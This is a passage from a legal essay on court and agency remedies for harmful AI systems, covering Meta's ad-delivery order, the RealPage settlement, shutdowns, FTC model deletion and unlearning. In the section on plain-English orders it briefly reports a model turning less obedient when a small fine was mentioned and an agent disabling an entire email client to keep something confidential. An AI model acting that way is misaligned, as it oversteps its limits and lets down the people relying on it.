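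Even so, the order seems to have been worthwhile. Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, for which no court had set a target. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its variance stayed above 10 per cent, much as it did without the correction. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the binding target mattered more than the technology.

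The Meta order also avoids part of the proxy problem. It required Meta to estimate race and measure the outcome, which can reveal a disparity whichever proxy caused it. An order to ignore race, by contrast, may leave every proxy for race in place. The higher cost was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided an ad's budget between groups, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system, at a lower cost. A company free to choose its method may not choose the best one for everyone else. A court could add a second target, such as requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total displays.

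### Rules for training data: RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The government sued it in 2024, alleging that the software drew on competing landlords' private data and helped them align their prices. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains a proposed judgment that mainly controls what goes into the software. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

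When the software recommends a rent, it generally must not use private data from competing properties. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. The department treats data that is at least 16 months old as meeting the second condition, since only about 7 per cent of leases run for more than a year. RealPage's existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models that use private data must not distinguish areas within the country at all. If a current model breaks these rules, RealPage has to retrain it, so nobody has to find out what the old model learned or remove it piece by piece.

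Other terms change the software's design. According to the complaint, the software would recommend rents above its ceiling but not below its floor. RealPage must now let recommended rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage. RealPage must also let landlords reject recommendations.

Compliance should be easier to check here than in a typical dispute over what a model has learned, because an auditor can look up the age of a lease. RealPage must pay for a monitor for at least three years, and the government can inspect its code and its records of how it trains the software. But the judgment sets no target for rents, so perfect compliance would not prove that landlords were competing. A model may still learn from old data how much rent tenants will tolerate, and many landlords will still rely on the same models.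 The department can seek more relief within five years if it decides that the judgment has not fully fixed the problem.

The order may also have changed little. In Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, RealPage said its products were "already, or imminently will be, aligned" with the terms. The terms may have been mild, or the lawsuit may already have pushed RealPage to change. Several states are still pursuing their own claims and have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

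Courts have also approved orders that require design changes. In August 2026 a federal judge entered a judgment approving a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 27 state attorneys general (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). Meta must change features that the states had described as addictive and harmful to children.

All of these orders came out of settlements, so companies that knew their own systems helped negotiate the terms. Lemley and Casey were worried about judges drafting orders alone. The Meta and RealPage terms show that an order to change a learning machine's behaviour can be precise, but they are weak evidence that a judge could write one if the company insisted it could not be done.

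### Orders in plain English

In their first objection, Lemley and Casey assume that machines lack common sense and follow their instructions, "no more, no less." Language models have weakened both assumptions. Given the double-yellow-line rule in ordinary English, a current model can usually infer that a driver may cross the line to save a child, without anyone having to list the exceptions.

But a model that can find a sensible exception may also find a bad one. In the toner-buying test, Gemini 3 Flash became much less obedient when the prompt mentioned a small and unlikely fine. Violating an injunction carries a penalty, so a company might do better to leave the penalty out when it passes the injunction on to a model. Models can also follow an instruction by absurd means. One agent disabled its whole email client to keep something confidential. Injunctions were attractive for machines because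 fixed code is almost certain to obey, and a court gives up some of that certainty when the machine receives the order in ordinary language.

The second objection is somewhat weaker for language models. A business that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can often give it written instructions and filter its answers. The business may therefore be able to comply with an injunction without the supplier's help, at least until the supplier replaces the model and the new one responds differently to the same instructions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a rule for government agencies that would specify when an update to an AI system is significant enough to require new legal procedures. A court could similarly require new tests whenever a company under an injunction changes its model.

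Rule 65(d) still applies when a chatbot can be instructed in plain English, because the rule protects the people and companies that risk contempt. A company may tell its own chatbot to obey the law, but a judge can't simply order the company to do so. The judge has to choose a result that somebody can check, which is awkward for a chatbot. Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a false accusation against a named person, and the company's best efforts reduce the failures to one in 10,000 answers. If users ask about that person a million times, the chatbot will repeat the accusation about 100 times. Under a flat ban, the company would breach the order each time, however hard it had tried. If the court set a target like Meta's instead, it would have to tell the victim that about 100 false accusations were acceptable.

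## Shutting machines down and deleting models

If the court cannot accept those 100 false accusations, it can order the company to switch the chatbot off. Lemley and Casey call a court-ordered shutdown the "robot death penalty". They would use it when a robot is causing unjustified harm that nobody can stop any other way, because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. A shutdown is crude, but nobody has to translate it into code or predict how the machine will respond. It may also help engineers find the fault, because they can run tests on an idle machine that they could not run on one in use.

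Courts already order the killing of pets that repeatedly attack, and they can shut down machines that are unreasonably dangerous. Lemley and Casey therefore think a court could probably shut down a robot over its owner's objections. The owner would still have a right to due process before losing valuable property. They also leave open the possibility that the law will one day give some robots rights, including a right not to be shut down without due process.

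### Every copy of the code

Suppose a driverless car has learned to ignore cyclists and hits one. Scrapping only that car would leave every other car with the same code on the road. Lemley and Casey regard scrapping the one car as the purest form of punching a robot, so they use "shutting down" to mean destroying all copies of the code. The company could still sell robots that run different code. If a faulty part in one batch caused the problem, the company would have to scrap only that batch.

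Some fleets, such as Tesla's cars, also improve by learning from one another's experience. If such a fleet learned something dangerous, a court would have to stop the whole fleet unless engineers could identify and isolate the faulty input.

A remote update could reach cars already sold, but courts generally cannot take property without due process from owners who aren't parties to the case. Lemley and Casey find a court-ordered update easier to justify if owners can refuse it, and they think the company can probably stop supporting the old version. They object to an "upgrade" that simply disables a product someone has bought. An optional update is an incomplete remedy, however, because cars whose owners refuse it keep running the dangerous code.

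A court can more easily shut down a chatbot that runs only on its company's servers. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, a complete shutdown may be impossible. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes that an order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies of its LLaMA model that other people hold.

### Rollback, and closing the worst 10 per cent

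Lemley and Casey want shutdowns to be rare. A machine that learns for itself may pick up useful abilities along with harmful ones, and the two may be related. Deleting its code destroys both and closes off a line of innovation. Before a shutdown, they would require strong evidence that the machine does more harm than good and that less intrusive remedies would not work. They are more willing to shut down a substandard robot if competing robots can replace it.

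A milder option is to roll the robot back to an earlier version that worked, then change that version so that it does not fail the same way again. Lemley and Casey think this is often better than patching a self-learning robot whose decisions its designers may not understand.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars kills 20 people a year, and human drivers would kill 30 over the same distance. The cars then learn something that raises the number of deaths to 35. Replacing the fleet with human drivers would save five lives a year, while restoring the earlier version of the software would save 15. That works only if the company has kept the earlier version and can tell when the problem began, so a court or regulator could usefully require companies to keep old versions.

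This caution is hard to reconcile with another of Lemley and Casey's suggestions, which is to shut down the worst 10 per cent of robots in a category every year as one way to enforce robotic reasonableness. Such a rule would give a carmaker a reason to fit the $60 sensor even if none of its rivals had. But some robots will always rank in the worst 10 per cent, so the rule would keep shutting systems down even if all of them were safer than any human driver.

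Many of the closures would also depend on luck. If ten equally safe fleets each averaged ten serious crashes a year, the unluckiest would typically have about 15 in a given year, and the rule would shut it down. The proposal takes up only half a sentence in "Remedies for Robots". It would work better as a way to choose which systems to investigate.

### How the FTC began deleting models

The closest thing to a robot death penalty in American practice is model deletion, also known as algorithmic disgorgement. Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used settlements to make companies destroy models they trained on data they had obtained or used unlawfully.

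Deleting only the data would leave much of the problem unsolved. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 pieces of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT. A model can also infer private facts, such as a person's health or religion, about people who were never in the data. Companies usually want data to build something with it, so a company that deletes the data but keeps the model still has much of what it gained.

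The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The firm had to delete the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part," from it. Settlements with Facebook and Google earlier in 2019 had not required as much deletion. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, objected that both companies had kept the technology involved.

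The second order shows the remedy in more detail. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company promised not to apply face recognition to users' photos unless they switched it on, then switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept photos from accounts that users had closed. The terms appear in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021:

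- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete its "face embeddings", which are numerical descriptions of faces, for all users who had not expressly consented to them.
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever's users.

For each deletion, the company had to give the FTC written confirmation under penalty of perjury. A year later Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had complied. It added that it had trained the technology it was selling on public datasets, images of consenting employees and images bought abroad, not on data from the Ever app. It also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world, so losing the old models had not ruined the company.

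The order may not have hurt Paravision much. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported that when the order became final, the company said it had already deleted the data and the algorithms. The public evidence of deletion is the company's own statement, and an outsider would struggle to prove that no copy survived.

In December 2023 the FTC went further, filing a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over how it had *used* face recognition. As the law firm Mintz explains in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the FTC alleged that the chain ran the system in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards, and that false matches led to bans and police reports. The order still followed the earlier pattern, requiring Rite Aid to delete the images and any models "derived in whole or in part" from them.

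Wilf-Townsend lists similar orders up to January 2025, when the FTC finalized two against the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. The FTC did not always require deletion. Its 2023 order against Ring, a maker of home cameras, made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible". The same year, the agency let Amazon keep models it had already trained on children's voice recordings, barring it only from training on recordings it should have deleted.

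A 2026 case departed further from the pattern. The FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid had given an unrelated company nearly three million users' photos, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement, announced in March, forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention any duty to delete data or models.

The recipient, the AI company Clarifai, deleted them anyway. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014 and did not say how long it had used the models. Deleting a model that late prevents further harm, but it may take away little of what the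 company gained.

### A trace of unlawful data

Wilf-Townsend mainly criticizes the words "in whole or in part". He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He also rejects the name "algorithmic disgorgement", because disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to a wrong, whereas deletion also takes value that came from lawful data.

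For example, one company might unlawfully obtain 10,000 photographs and use only those to train a small face-recognition model worth $2 million. Another might buy the same photographs from a supplier and mix them with a billion others to train an image model worth $100 million. The FTC's usual wording would require both companies to destroy their models.

Disgorgement would take all of the first model's value, because all of it comes from unlawful data, but very little of the second's. The photographs make up 0.001 per cent of the second model's training data, so if every photograph contributed equally, they would account for $1,000 of its value. Deletion would cost the second company $100 million, which is 100,000 times that amount. It would also let anyone with a $1,000 claim demand a large settlement by threatening a $100 million asset. Wilf-Townsend expects private plaintiffs to exploit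 this, since they have less reason than a public agency to hold back. The *New York Times*, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles.

His alternative starts by roughly estimating how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the court considers whether the defendant knowingly broke the law, and compares the harm of keeping the model with the harm of deleting it, including harm to outsiders. It also considers whether a milder remedy would work, such as a filter on the model's output or a fee each time the model reproduces the plaintiff's work.

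Wilf-Townsend compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive and the builder didn't know about it. Under this test, the first company would lose its model, and the second would probably keep its own if it had reasonably trusted the supplier. But the second company could lose its model too if the model could reproduce somebody's private photograph and no filter reliably stopped it, because a photograph can seriously harm the person in it even if it adds only ten cents to the model's value.

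In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, the law professor Margot Kaminski questions the first step. Deletion is appealing partly because nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy or on the gain from misused data. If a court must first measure what the data contributed, much of that advantage disappears.

The second model shows why her objection is a strong one. The $1,000 figure assumes that all photographs are equally useful, but these 10,000 might be the only ones of young children, and the company would lose a $5 million contract without them. The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without those photographs. Retraining could be very expensive, and it would leave the company with a clean model, so it could simply delete the old one.

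Wilf-Townsend replies in advance that a court rarely needs a precise figure. It can tell without a calculation, for example, that one novel contributed very little to GPT-4. This argument is convincing when the contribution is very small or very large. It helps less when a company further trains a general model on a small, unlawful and very useful dataset, a case he admits will need care.

Proportionality also weakens deterrence. A company that risks losing $1,000 has little reason to check where its photographs came from. Even if victims discovered such misuse only once in 100 times, the detection formula would raise the penalty to just $100,000, a thousandth of the model's value. The "no bad bytes" rule would make companies check, but it might also stop some of them from building useful models. Fines for failing to check would be a more sensible way to deter misuse, though the FTC often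 can't impose them. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way to recover money from wrongdoers. Kaminski suspects that the agency's leaders were developing model deletion as a replacement.

### Tainted data and dangerous products

Rite Aid's case suggests that model deletion is two remedies, as Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. One responds to how a company obtained its training data, and aims to take away an unlawful gain. The other responds to the harm a system does in use. It resembles the recall of a dangerous product, which a regulator can order even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong.

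The difference affects what a court should ask. A model trained on stolen photographs may be safe, so evidence about its accuracy would be irrelevant. If a model is dangerous but was trained on lawful data, a court would waste time measuring what each photograph contributed. Lemley and Casey justify the robot death penalty by the harm a robot is causing, so it belongs with recalls.

Lee points out that regulators can begin a recall with a warning label or a repair before they stop production and require refunds. Rollback would fit easily into this sequence. The FTC generally orders destruction straight away, which is strange when the main problem may be that a shop used the system carelessly.

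Deletion can also harm the wrong company. One firm may collect the data, another train a large model on it, and hundreds more build products on that model. Lee argues that destroying the model may barely affect the firm that broke the law, while harming businesses that did nothing wrong. In the OkCupid case, the FTC accused OkCupid of breaking its promises, but Clarifai, which it did not accuse, was the company that deleted its models. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photographs, so Clarifai had less reason to object than a hospital would if it had built a scheduling tool on someone else's model.

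### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining the whole model, could make some of these choices less stark. A company that plans ahead can train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, then retrain only the parts that used the unlawful data. More often, engineers have to adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on that data.

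This would suit the company with a billion photographs, if it worked. Wilf-Townsend cites a 2024 evaluation called MUSE, by Weijia Shi and colleagues, which found that unlearning methods generally failed to prevent privacy leaks to the standard the data's owners would expect, and could make a model worse at other tasks. Newer methods may do better, but a court should not accept a company's assurance that unlearning has worked. It could require independent testers to try to extract the data before and after the change, and set a maximum success rate.

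Unlearning is also a better remedy for continuing harm than for unlawful gain. Suppose the first company made its model forget all 10,000 faces but keep its general skill at comparing faces. The people in the photographs would be safer, but the company would keep a skill it acquired entirely from their pictures. To take away that gain, the court would still have to order deletion or a payment.

### Shutdown by government

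Governments can also take an AI system out of use without asking a court to find that it has harmed anyone. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems, as Jotwell notes. In European product law, withdrawal stops further supply of a product, and recall also covers products that customers already have. Authorities can act on a risk before anyone is hurt, whereas a court applying the robot death penalty would normally start with harm that a particular plaintiff had proved or was about to suffer. The court would also have more trouble reaching copies in other people's hands.

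The US government used a different power, export controls, in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The government can impose them without proving that the technology has injured anyone or persuading a judge that milder remedies would fail. The withdrawal was much less drastic than a robot death penalty, because the models survived and were back after 19 days. But for a business that relied on one of them, it would have felt much like a court-ordered shutdown, without the chance to argue against it first.
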